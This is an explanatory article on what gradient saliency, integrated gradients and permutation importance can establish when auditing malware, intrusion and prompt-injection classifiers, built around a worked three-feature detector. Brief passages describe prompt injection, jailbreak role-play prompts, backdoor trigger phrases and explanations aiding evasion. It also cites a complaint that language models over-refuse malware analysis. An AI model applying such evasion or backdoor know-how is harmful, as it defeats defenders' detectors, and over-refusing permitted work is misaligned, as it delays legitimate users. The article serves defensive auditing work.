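# Post-hoc explanation of security classifiers: what gradient saliency, permutation importance and counterfactuals can support in an audit

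## What is a security classifier, and what would an audit of one need to establish?

A security classifier is a trained model that scores an input as malicious or benign and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. The input may be a program file, a network connection, an email or text sent to a language model. Older tools matched inputs against signatures, rules that people write for known threats, and anyone could look up the rule that triggered an alert. A classifier learns its rule from labelled examples and usually returns a score without a reason.

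Post-hoc explanation is an attempt to account for a trained model's behaviour without changing the model. For a single input, gradient saliency measures how sensitive the output is to a small change in each property. Permutation importance measures how much shuffling one property's values across a dataset increases the model's error. A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of an input, usually as close as possible to the original, that receives a different decision. Security teams more often use SHAP and LIME, which estimate each property's share in a decision by querying the model on many altered inputs. What any of these methods can prove in an audit depends on how the classifier works and what the auditor wants to show.

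### From input to alert

Every detector of this kind starts by measuring properties of the input, called features. The model receives only these features.

Malware detectors often classify files without running them. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program as a list of 2,568 numbers covering its size, byte entropy, suspicious strings, header fields, code-signing certificates and other features. Byte entropy measures how evenly a file uses the 256 possible byte values. It is useful because malware authors often pack (compress or encrypt) their code, and *Accuracy and Efficiency Trade-Offs in LLM-Based Malware Detection and Explanation* (2025) gives packing as the reason malicious files so often have unusual byte distributions. The Windows functions that a program imports are another standard clue, since they hint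 at what it can do. Joyce and colleagues trained a model that adds the outputs of many small decision trees into one score. At the threshold where 1% of benign files trigger an alert, it caught 94.48% of the malicious ones.

Encryption, privacy rules and traffic volume limit the inspection of packet contents, as *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) points out. The usual input to an intrusion detector is therefore a flow, a summary of one connection by its duration, packet sizes, flags and timing. *Navigating the Latent Manifold* (2026) starts from about 80 such measurements and drops the IP addresses and port numbers because they could introduce "cheating effects". If all the attacks in a recorded dataset come from a few machines, for example, a model can learn to recognize those machines' addresses instead of the attacks.

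A malicious-prompt detector takes text as input. The text may be a user's request to a chatbot, or a web page, email or database record that an AI agent has fetched and in which an attacker may have hidden instructions (an attack known as prompt injection). The features are usually the words and word fragments that a small language model processes, though *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) uses the internal activations of a larger language model. In both cases the detector outputs a probability of attack, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it raises an alert. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a typical method. It scores a set of benign prompts, sets the threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores so that about one benign prompt in a hundred raises an alert, and does not change it afterwards.

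The decision threshold is easy to overlook when reading an explanation. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) separates a detector's ability to rank malicious prompts above benign ones from its ability to make allow-or-block decisions that are acceptable to a business. Most explanation methods explain the score, but whether that score led to an alert also depends on the threshold the operator set, which is not an input feature.

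### What makes security a hard case

Attacks are rare, and this limits what any alert can mean. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small site that logs a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each of which touches ten records. The chance that a given record belongs to an intrusion is then P(I) = 20/1,000,000 = 0.00002. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that an alarm is real is

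P(I | A) = P(I) · P(A | I) / [ P(I) · P(A | I) + P(not I) · P(A | not I) ]

where P(A | I) is the detection rate and P(A | not I) the false-alarm rate. Suppose the detector catches every intrusion. If it also raises one false alarm per 100,000 benign records, about two thirds of its alarms are real. At one false alarm per 1,000, about 2% are. The detection rate matters far less: cutting it from 100% to 70% at the lower false-alarm rate only brings the share of real alarms down to about 58%. Networks have grown since 1999, and *BARS* (2026) puts the yield of a 1% false-positive rate on ten million benign flows a day at around 100,000 false alerts. A 1% rate looks respectable in a results table, but Joyce and colleagues note that many malware tasks need less than 0.1%.

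False alarms also do harm. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran harmless tool outputs from AI agents through fifteen prompt-injection detectors. One of them, PIGuard, gave the maximum score of 1.00 to a message confirming that a password had changed. An agent that drops flagged outputs would fail that user's task although nothing malicious had happened. Another, ProtectAI v2, flagged 30.1% of the harmless outputs on one benchmark, which stopped 69.1% of the tasks because a single flagged output stops a task. A high detection rate can hide false alarms. In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026), a published classifier caught every attack in the test set but also flagged 332 of the 418 benign prompts.

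Security features depend on one another. A flow record typically holds the mean, standard deviation, maximum and minimum of the same gaps between packets, and the maximum cannot be smaller than the mean. Changing one of these values alone may produce an off-distribution input, a combination of feature values that real data rarely or never contain. The model will still return a score for it, but training did nothing to make that score accurate. This is a practical problem for explanation methods, which commonly work by altering features and observing the output.

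Classifiers also face drift, because software, networks and attacks change after training. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) stresses that some features drift much more than others within the same detection problem. Joyce and colleagues trained a classifier on 52 weeks of files and tested it on the next 12. The area under its precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.997 for the full test set but 0.90 for malware families that were missing from the training data. Part of that gap arises because the new families made up a much smaller share of the files in their test.

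Some of the change is deliberate. *EMBER2024* includes 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal detected when the files were first submitted. The benchmark's own classifiers also performed poorly on them. Liu treats the detection rates in *Passing the Test You Trained On* as upper bounds, because an attacker who studied a particular detector would push them lower. But an attack must still work, which limits what attackers can disguise. For example, traffic meant to knock out a server by flooding it must still arrive in high volume.

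### Who wants an explanation

*SoK* (Nadeem, Vos and colleagues, 2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in security, sorts the people who use explanations into model users, model designers and adversaries. A slightly different division helps in an audit.

The analyst works in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews alerts and responds to incidents. Analysts must decide whether to act on one alert while others wait, and they may later have to justify the decision to a customer. The engineer who maintains the model is interested in patterns across many decisions. *SoK* (Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues, 2022), another survey, gives the example of a developer who checks that a malware classifier relies on relevant properties of malware and not on accidental ones.

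An outside auditor did not build the model and does not run it, but has to sign a statement about it that other people will rely on, sometimes because the law requires one. The person affected could be a programmer whose legitimate software a scanner has quarantined, or a user whose agent stopped halfway through paying a bill. Security staff can be affected too. In *The safety penalty*, an opinion piece from the security vendor Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) complains that language models refuse legitimate requests to analyse malware and so delay defenders during live incidents. Bianco is writing about model refusals in general and does not measure any particular classifier, but the complaint is one that a wrongly flagged person would make.

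People in that position mostly want to know what would have to be different for the decision to change. Attackers want to know this too, which is why Nadeem and colleagues count adversaries among the users of explanations. An attacker can use a detailed answer meant for an honest programmer to evade the classifier.

These people also differ in what they can get at. White-box access includes the model's parameters, and black-box access allows only queries and their outputs. The engineer normally has the former. Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, mention the remote audit of a learning service as a natural use for black-box methods, and caution that such methods can miss information that the model's structure and parameters would provide. (Nadeem and colleagues use "white-box model" in another sense, for a model simple enough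 to read directly, such as a decision tree.)

### Five claims an audit might make

Audit statements about a classifier can sound alike and need very different evidence. In rising order of difficulty:

1. This decision depended on these features.
2. The model as a whole relies on these features.
3. The model does not rely on a shortcut.
4. The model will behave well on new data.
5. This alert was correct.

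A local explanation describes what a single decision depended on. It is often an attribution, which gives each feature a number for its share in the decision. Saying that a decision depended on a feature makes sense only in comparison with another value of that feature. For example, saying that a score depended on entropy can mean that a slightly lower entropy would have given a slightly lower score, or that an ordinary entropy value would have cancelled the alert, and either can be true without the other.

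The claim also needs faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computes. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Bhusal and colleagues describe a detector whose port-scan alerts deserve trust if the explanation points to many short connections with few successful logins, because experts expect that pattern from a port scan. But an unfaithful method could produce the same explanation for a model that relied on other features, and an expert would still find it convincing. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) therefore recommends that researchers judge explanations in intrusion detection by measured criteria rather than by plausibility.

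A global explanation describes what the model relies on across a dataset, so any claim based on it must specify the dataset. A feature that decides one alert in ten thousand will barely affect an average, even if that alert is the only one that matters.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with malice. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends using explanation methods to find shortcuts. Warnecke and colleagues used such methods to examine four security systems, and in all four they found features that contributed strongly to the predictions but had nothing to do with security. Showing that a model has no shortcuts is much harder, because an auditor would have to rule out every feature and combination of features. The auditor would also need knowledge from outside the model to tell which features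 are accidents of data collection.

A suspiciously good result is sometimes the only hint that a classifier has learned the wrong thing. Campos (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, found that a classifier recognised cross-site scripting surprisingly often, even though the malicious code in that attack sits in the content of a web request, which flow data do not include. Campos suspects that the model learned traces of the software that generated the simulated attacks, such as packet timing, but did not confirm this.

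The usual test scores are a poor guide to how a classifier will behave on new data. A single attack campaign produces thousands of near-identical flows, and a random split puts some of them in the training set and others in the test set. Campos reproduced the near-perfect results that this gives on a popular dataset, CIC-IDS2017, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, at best 1) of 0.997. When whole campaigns were held out of training, the best F1 score was 0.596. The models' weaknesses explain only part of that drop. On a version of the same traffic with corrected labels and flow records, the best score under the strict test was 0.949, and some held-out campaigns used attack tools that were absent from the training data. Fomin saw a smaller drop with prompt classifiers. The probability that a malicious prompt outscored a benign one was 0.996 in ordinary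 cross-validation and 0.912 on datasets that were not used in training. In Fomin's interpretable versions of these classifiers, between 28% and 44% of the top features got their weight from the inclusion of particular datasets in training. An explanation that reveals such features is a good reason to expect poor performance on new data, but one that reveals none is much weaker grounds for confidence, since it describes the model only on inputs that have already been collected.

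An auditor cannot tell from the model alone whether an alert was correct. Suppose two packed programs have exactly the same feature values, but one is ransomware and the other is a commercial installer. The classifier gives both the same score, and any explanation computed from the model and those feature values must also be the same, even though only the alert on the ransomware is correct. More detailed features would make such pairs rarer, but the explanations would still depend only on the model and the features. To tell the two programs apart, an investigator has to run them, read the logs or ask whoever installed them.

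The labels that researchers treat as ground truth are also findings of this sort, and they can change. Joyce and colleagues label a file malicious when at least five unrelated antivirus products detect it, and benign when none detects it in a rescan at least 30 days later. Their 6,315 evasive files looked clean on the first day and malicious a month or more later, although the files had not changed.

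An auditor who certifies alerts as correct also has to say what "correct" means, because an alert can accurately describe an event that isn't an intrusion. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, examines 115 million network alerts from the SOC of an American supercomputing centre. Only 0.01% had any link to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, which are alerts that match a real security event with an innocent explanation. For example, an alert may flag an outdated version of Java that the SOC already knows about and tolerates for the sake of a legacy system. The figures come from one unusually open research network, and hand-written rules raised the alerts, so they don't measure the accuracy of trained classifiers. The ambiguity about what counts as correct still applies to those classifiers,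 though. Practitioners interviewed for *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, also attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers.

### A detector small enough to check by hand

Real detectors have too many parameters for anyone to see at a glance whether an explanation is faithful. An invented one with three features avoids the problem. It scores Windows programs on:

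- e, the byte entropy, on a scale from 0 to 1;
- s, the share of the program's imported functions that are suspicious, also from 0 to 1;
- t, a marker that is 1 if a particular build tool produced the file and 0 otherwise.

Suppose most of the malicious files in the training data came from a collection in which that build tool happened to be common. The tool does nothing harmful, but its marker would predict malice in the training data, which makes the marker a shortcut. Real files carry similar traces. Many Windows programs contain a "Rich header", an undocumented record of how the program was compiled and linked, and *EMBER2024* includes it among its features. Whether such a trace becomes a shortcut depends on where the training files came from.

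The detector computes a raw score

z = 6e + 2s + 3t − 6

and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It flags the file when z is at least 0, which is the same as a probability of at least 0.5.

File A has e = 0.9, s = 0.5 and t = 1. Its raw score is 5.4 + 1.0 + 3.0 − 6 = 3.4, which gives a probability of about 0.97, and the detector flags it. A typical benign file has e = 0.6, s = 0.1 and t = 0. Its raw score is 3.6 + 0.2 + 0 − 6 = −2.2, which gives a probability of about 0.10.

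| File | e | s | t | z | Probability | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 3.4 | 0.97 | yes |
| Typical benign file | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 | −2.2 | 0.10 | no |
| The same benign file, made with the marked build tool | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.69 | yes |

In the last row, a programmer switches to the marked build tool and changes nothing else. Because of the shortcut, this adds 3 to the raw score, and the detector starts to flag a harmless program. The formula makes this obvious here, but an auditor of a working detector has to find it out from explanations and tests.

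## What does gradient saliency show about a single alert?

For a detector with output f and input x = (x₁, …, x_d), the gradient saliency of feature i is the rate at which f changes with xᵢ alone, written as the partial derivative

gᵢ(x) = ∂f(x) / ∂xᵢ

and the list of all these derivatives is the gradient. Image researchers draw the numbers as a heat map over the pixels, hence the common name "saliency map". Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, treat the gradient as the counterpart, in a deep network, of the coefficients that people read off a linear model.

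The three-feature detector described above has a linear raw score, z = 6e + 2s + 3t − 6, so the gradient of z is (6, 2, 3) for File A and for every other file. The probability p bends, and its gradient differs from file to file. By the chain rule,

∂p/∂xᵢ = p(1 − p) · ∂z/∂xᵢ

For File A, p is about 0.97 and p(1 − p) is about 0.031, so the saliency is 0.19 for entropy, 0.06 for suspicious imports and 0.09 for the build-tool marker.

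These numbers support a claim about how sensitive this model is to small changes at this input. If File A's entropy drops from 0.9 to 0.8, the gradient predicts that the probability will fall by 0.019, which is close to the real fall of 0.025. If the entropy drops to 0.3, the gradient predicts a probability of 0.86, still a confident alert, but the detector gives 0.45 and the alert disappears. So the gradient can't show whether a large change in entropy would have cancelled the alert.

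The ranking also depends on units. Analysts often express byte entropy in bits, from 0 to 8. On that scale, the same detector's coefficient for entropy is 0.75 instead of 6, so entropy falls from first place to last even though the detector's decisions stay the same.

### Surer alerts, fainter maps

A file with all three features at 1 has a raw score of 5 and a probability of 0.993, which is higher than File A's. Yet the gradient of the probability with respect to entropy is only about 0.04, a fifth of File A's. For a file exactly on the threshold, it would be 1.5. The weight on entropy is 6 in all three cases, but the gradient shrinks as the logistic function flattens out near 1, an effect called saturation. An analyst who compared the three maps might therefore wrongly conclude that entropy matters least in the alert with the highest probability.

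Computing the gradient of z instead of p fixes the problem here, and many implementations do this. It doesn't work in every case, because the internal units of a deep network can saturate too. Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x does, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, even though x alone raised the output.

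### Multiplying by the input, or averaging over noise

Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value, xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. For File A's raw score, this gives 5.4, 1.0 and 3.0. The units cancel, so measuring entropy in bits also gives 5.4. But any feature with the value 0 gets an attribution of 0, however strongly the detector responds to it. The typical benign file has t = 0, so its build-tool marker gets no attribution, even though switching the marker on would be enough to flag the file. In security data, the absence of something, such as a code signature, is often evidence, and this method gives it no attribution if the feature encodes absence as 0.

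Raw gradients in deep networks also tend to be noisy. *SmoothGrad* (2017) deals with this by adding random noise to the input many times and averaging the resulting maps:

SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) · Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

where each εₖ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. The usual noise level, according to *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), has a standard deviation of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest pixel value.

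A photograph is still recognizable after a little noise is added, but a noisy feature vector may not describe any possible file. File A has t = 1, so half of its noisy copies have a build-tool marker above 1. Entropy exceeds its maximum in about 16% of the copies with 10% noise and about 31% with 20% noise. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes some of the noise that SmoothGrad leaves even in images to out-of-range samples, and the problem should be worse for features with hard limits.

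### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method needs a baseline, a reference input x′ with which to compare x. It follows the straight line from x′ to x and accumulates the gradient on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, with all the features changing in proportion. The integral is the average derivative for feature i along this line, and the factor in front is the distance that the feature moves. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) separates the formula into these two parts, which helps when reading a result because a large attribution may mean that the model's output changes steeply with that feature, or only that the feature's value is far from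 its baseline.

In the flat-topped example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the derivative is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average derivative, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

That is no accident. Integrated gradients satisfy a property called completeness:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives a one-line proof. Let g(α) be the output at the point α along the line. By the chain rule, g′(α) is the sum over features of the output's partial derivative with respect to feature i times (xᵢ − x′ᵢ). Integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the difference between the two outputs. Integrating the sum term by term gives the attributions, so they add up to that difference.

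Software approximates the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually come within 5% of the right total, though a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the total against f(x) − f(x′) and adding points if it is off. An auditor should repeat this check, which takes little compute, but it only catches numerical error. Every baseline passes it, and Sarpong and Commey point out that every smooth path between the same two endpoints does too, even though different paths divide the total differently.

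The division of the change in output among features is partly a matter of convention, even with a fixed baseline. Suppose the output is min(x₁, x₂), the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients assign the whole change to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller feature all along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley approach, on which SHAP builds, switches the features from baseline to input one at a time, averages over the possible orders and assigns half the change to each feature. Sundararajan and colleagues, who gave this example, admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

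### Compared with what?

The choice of baseline can decide which feature comes top. For File A:

| Method and baseline | e | s | t | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients on z, all features at zero | 5.4 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 9.4 |
| Integrated gradients on z, typical benign file | 1.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 5.6 |
| Integrated gradients on z, benign file made with the marked build tool | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 2.6 |
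| Integrated gradients on the probability, typical benign file | 0.279 | 0.124 | 0.465 | 0.868 |

With an all-zero baseline, entropy gets the most credit, 5.4 points, and the alert looks like a sensible response to packed code, but 3.6 of those points come from entropy that an ordinary benign program also has. Against the typical benign file, entropy gets 1.8 and the harmless build-tool marker gets the most credit. Against a benign file from the same build tool, the marker gets zero, because a feature with the same value in the input and the baseline gets no credit. A software company that built all its programs with that tool and used one of them as the baseline would never see the classifier's reliance on the marker in this kind of explanation.

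These attributions are all correct answers to different questions. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026), a study of attribution in Earth-science models, describes making the question clear as an advantage of using an explicit baseline. An attribution without its baseline is therefore hard to interpret.

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that scores near zero and contains no signal, such as a black image. The all-zero file meets the first condition, with a probability of 0.002, but it may not meet the second, because a zero can carry information. An entropy of zero describes a file made of one repeated byte, which cannot be a working Windows program. Zero in a flow record might mean a connection that lasted no time and carried no packets. Zero in a yes-or-no field such as "has a valid signature" means no, which may itself be suspicious. If engineers have standardised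 the features by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, zero means average. Two teams that report a "zero baseline" for the same classifier may therefore have compared the alert with different things. Warnecke and colleagues, who rate integrated gradients among the best methods for security systems, give a vector of zeros as their example of a baseline.

Unrealistic baselines cause a second problem. The straight line from such a baseline to a real input starts among off-distribution inputs, and integrated gradients give the derivatives there the same weight as any others. The mean of the data is not a safe alternative. Sarpong and Commey note that the average image in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, is a plain grey rectangle, and a mean flow record could similarly combine values that never occur together.

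In image classification, the choice of baseline measurably affects how faithful an integrated gradients map is. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) applied the method to 500 ImageNet pictures and scored the maps on a faithfulness measure where higher is better. With all else unchanged, the score was 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the mean colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the picture. Malware and network features have no obvious equivalent of blurring, so these figures don't identify the best baseline for a security classifier, but they suggest that using zero by default is careless.

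One remedy, called expected gradients, is to average over many baselines drawn from real data. *FRInGe* (2026) describes it as a way to depend less on any single reference. In the small detector, if a tenth of the reference files came from the marked build tool, the marker's attribution would be 3 × 0.9 = 2.7. The auditor still has to choose the reference files. For a disputed alert, benign files of the same kind seem the natural choice, such as other installers if the file is an installer. It would be better to also use a second set from a different source, in case the first shares the shortcut.

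### Access, trees and yes-or-no features

All these methods need white-box access because software computes the gradient in a backward pass, which starts at the output and applies the chain rule layer by layer until it reaches the input. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) reports that, in one audit of image classifiers, gradient times input took one ordinary run of the model and one backward pass per image, while integrated gradients and SmoothGrad took 16 of each. That is little enough computation to explain every alert in a queue. An outsider who can only query the model could estimate each derivative by changing one feature slightly and comparing scores, but the 2,568 features of the *EMBER2024* malware benchmark would require 2,568 extra queries per file. If the service rounds its scores, small changes to a feature may not change the reported score, and if it returns only "malicious" or "benign",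 there is no score to compare.

For completeness to hold, the model's output must also be continuous everywhere and differentiable almost everywhere. Standard neural networks meet this condition, but tree ensembles, which are common in malware detection, do not. Suppose one tree adds 2 to the score when entropy exceeds 0.8. File A has an entropy of 0.9, so it gets the 2 points, but a tiny change in its entropy doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. The gradient is zero for every feature at almost every input, because a tree ensemble's score is made of flat steps. Integrated gradients therefore return zero along the line from the baseline to File A, even though the score rises by 2.

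The malware classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained on *EMBER2024* is built from decision trees, so an auditor can't usefully apply gradient saliency to it. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP, can compute exact Shapley values for trees. An auditor could also train a neural network to imitate the trees and take its gradients, but these would describe the neural network rather than the original classifier.

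When features are yes-or-no, two detectors that give every possible file the same score can still have different saliency maps. One of the systems that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt, for example, classifies PDF documents by 135 features, all reduced to 0 or 1. The derivative with respect to such a feature describes a small change, such as from 1 to 0.99, that no document can undergo. If the term 3t in the small detector is replaced with 3t², every file's score stays the same, because t is always 0 or 1. But the gradient with respect to t rises from 3 to 6 at t = 1 and falls from 3 to 0 at t = 0.

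Integrated gradients from t = 0 to t = 1 correctly give 3 for both versions. When two binary features interact, however, the attributions can differ between versions that agree on every real file. If u is another binary feature, the terms 3tu and 3t²u are equal on every real file. With both features on and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients give t and u 1.5 points each for 3tu, but give t 2 points and u 1 point for 3t²u. Flipping the value and rerunning the model is safer for binary features.

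### The sanity checks of 2018 and what became of them

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on the trained model. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, usually layer by layer from the output down, and compares the maps before and after. The second shuffles the training labels, trains a new model until it has memorised them, and compares its maps with the original model's. If a map hardly changes, it can't be explaining what the model learned.

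The tests used image classifiers. The plain gradient changed substantially when the weights were randomised, as it should. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values during the backward pass, gave nearly the same map whatever the weights were. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects in a picture without using a trained model. Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. Their maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of the network were randomised, but the signs of the attributions became unrelated to the original ones almost at once.

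The dispute over integrated gradients had begun a few months earlier, when Sundararajan and Taly (2018) answered a preliminary paper by some of the same researchers. That paper had compared maps without their signs and had used black baselines on pictures of handwritten digits, in which nearly 80% of the pixels are black. With a black baseline, those pixels get zero whatever the network, and the shared zeros push the rank correlation between two maps towards 1. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation fell to about 0.4, roughly what two random maps show when both are multiplied by the same picture. When they also restored the signs, it fell to zero. They added that this did not make the method trustworthy.

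The same problem arises with malware detectors. A feature vector that records which permissions an app requests or which strings a file contains is mostly zeros. An auditor who randomised such a detector and compared unsigned maps from a zero baseline would find a high correlation because the zero features get zero attribution in both maps. The comparison should keep the signs and leave out every feature that equals its baseline.

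Later critics questioned the test itself. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observed that a digit on a blank background is the only thing to highlight, so a trained and a random network may produce similar maps even if the method is sound. They built tasks in which only a known part of the image mattered, such as photographs combining two objects, one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed the test on these tasks and highlighted the right object. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that random noise gets an excellent score, since two noisy maps never resemble each other. They also argued that a faithful map should keep some of its structure when the upper layers are randomized, because a feature that the lower layers don't respond to stays irrelevant whatever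 happens above them. When they instead covered parts of the image and measured how the prediction changed, guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients.

Researchers still use the randomisation test, mostly in a smaller role. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for reporting on explainable AI, uses it to measure fidelity but adds that the explanation's accuracy also needs examining. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) runs it as a "complementary diagnostic tool" and cites the objections of Binder and colleagues. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains weather models, reports the result as "sensitivity" and reserves "faithfulness" for a separate test that deletes parts of the input. That distinction seems right. A true derivative depends on the weights by definition, so the plain gradient was always likely to pass. The test is more useful for catching modified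 methods and software faults that stop the map from depending on the model.

### Saliency over words

Text does not change by small amounts. For example, no word lies 1% of the way from "password" to "invoice". But language models convert each token (a word or word fragment) into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and these numbers can change by small amounts. The gradient has one value for each number, so an analyst has to combine those values into one score per token.

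*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses a typical method to find which words lead a language model to classify a prompt as a test rather than real use. The researchers made the model answer "Evaluation" or "Deployment" and took the difference between the raw scores of the two answers as the output f. They then averaged the gradient over 50 points between the baseline and the actual embeddings, multiplied it by the embeddings and summed the result for each token. A positive total meant that the token pushed the model towards "Evaluation". The same steps work for a classifier that chooses between "malicious" and "benign". The researchers also set the gradients of their own fixed instructions to zero, so the explanation leaves out any influence those instructions had.

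Summing the values within a token's embedding can hide the model's sensitivity to that token. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, repeated the randomisation test on a sentence classifier and found that token scores from integrated gradients became unrelated to the originals as soon as they randomised the first layer. Image maps, in contrast, had kept the outlines of the picture. They attribute the difference partly to the sum, because positive and negative values within an embedding cancel. This removes the misleading traces of the input, but it can also leave a token with a total near zero when the model is quite sensitive to it.

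The usual baseline for text is an embedding of all zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that this is not a valid input, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings close to zero, so zero can represent a word with no importance. With this baseline, they found that a question classifier treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, a plausible shortcut that few people would have thought to look for.

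The highlights an analyst sees also depend on how the scores are processed. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes the steps for SHAP, though they would be the same for gradients. The procedure adds up the scores of word fragments to score each word, then labels every word above a threshold as "unsafe", using the threshold that best reproduces a set of reference labels. Highlights chosen this way will tend to look reasonable to people, whether or not they reflect the model.

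A linear prompt detector doesn't need gradient saliency, because its weights can be read directly. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for prompt-injection detectors, uses one to find out why harmless prompts trigger alerts. Words such as "system", "disregard", "instructions" and "hidden" have large positive weights, but they also occur in innocent questions about security. The detector gave an injection probability of 0.85 to a request for help writing a system prompt that resists hijacking. The largest weights, however, are on "and", "the" and "you", which the analysis sets aside as generic. This may be justified, because the detector multiplies each weight by a value that is lower for words common to many prompts, so a large weight on "the" need not mean a large contribution. But an auditor should calculate the contributions before dropping words that have no obvious connection to injection,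 since those are the most likely signs of a shortcut.

*PIDS-Bench* also tests two neural detectors that raise the same kind of false alarm, and notes that nobody can inspect them in the same way. Gradients can be used instead, but they give a new set of weights for every prompt, so a finding about one prompt may not apply to the next. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) shows token attributions for one role-playing prompt, which asks for a copyrighted film script under cover of a "magical realm", and concludes that they validate the detector's core mechanism. The words that express the harmful request did contribute in all three language models tested, which is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a single prompt picked as an illustration.

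The sign of a token's score depends on which output the software differentiates. The detector in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (Chen, Xia and colleagues, 2025) raises an alert when a language model's confidence in the first token of its reply falls below a threshold. A token with a positive gradient on that confidence therefore counts against an alert, though a reader used to maliciousness scores would assume it counts towards one.

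A highlighted token may be only part of the cause. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) examined a sentence classifier that attackers had trained to misclassify sentences containing a secret phrase, such as "the silver quill". The phrases had several words, but the saliency consistently concentrated on a single token. An analyst who saw that token highlighted would have found part of the trigger, but would have to delete words and rerun the classifier to learn whether the token works alone or only with the words around it.

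## What does permutation importance show about a classifier as a whole?

Unlike a saliency map, which describes one alert, permutation importance measures how much shuffling one feature's values among the inputs raises a classifier's error over a whole dataset. The result is an average, so it can't explain any single alert.

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the method in 2001 for random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. An auditor needs only labelled data and a way to query the classifier, so the method works with black-box access and on the tree ensembles whose gradients are zero. The steps are:

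1. Run the classifier on a labelled test set and record its error.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, leaving the other columns and the labels in place.
3. Run the same classifier on the altered inputs, without retraining it, and record the error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second.
5. Repeat with fresh shuffles, average the differences, restore the column and go on to the next feature.

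For feature j, with n inputs and K shuffles, the score is

PIⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ⁽ᵏ'ʲ⁾)) − (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is the correct label, L is the loss (the penalty for a wrong answer), and xᵢ⁽ᵏ'ʲ⁾ is input i with the value that feature j received in shuffle k. If L is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, the score is the rise in the error rate.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the same idea for any fixed model as a ratio called model reliance. The numerator is the expected loss when the feature comes from one random input and everything else comes from another, and the denominator is the ordinary expected loss. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling the feature doubles the loss. The ratio can fall below 1 if, for example, the model treats a feature as a sign of malice but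 the feature indicates benign inputs in the test data. The ratio is undefined for a classifier that makes no errors, so the difference between the two losses is safer on the many intrusion benchmarks with near-perfect results.

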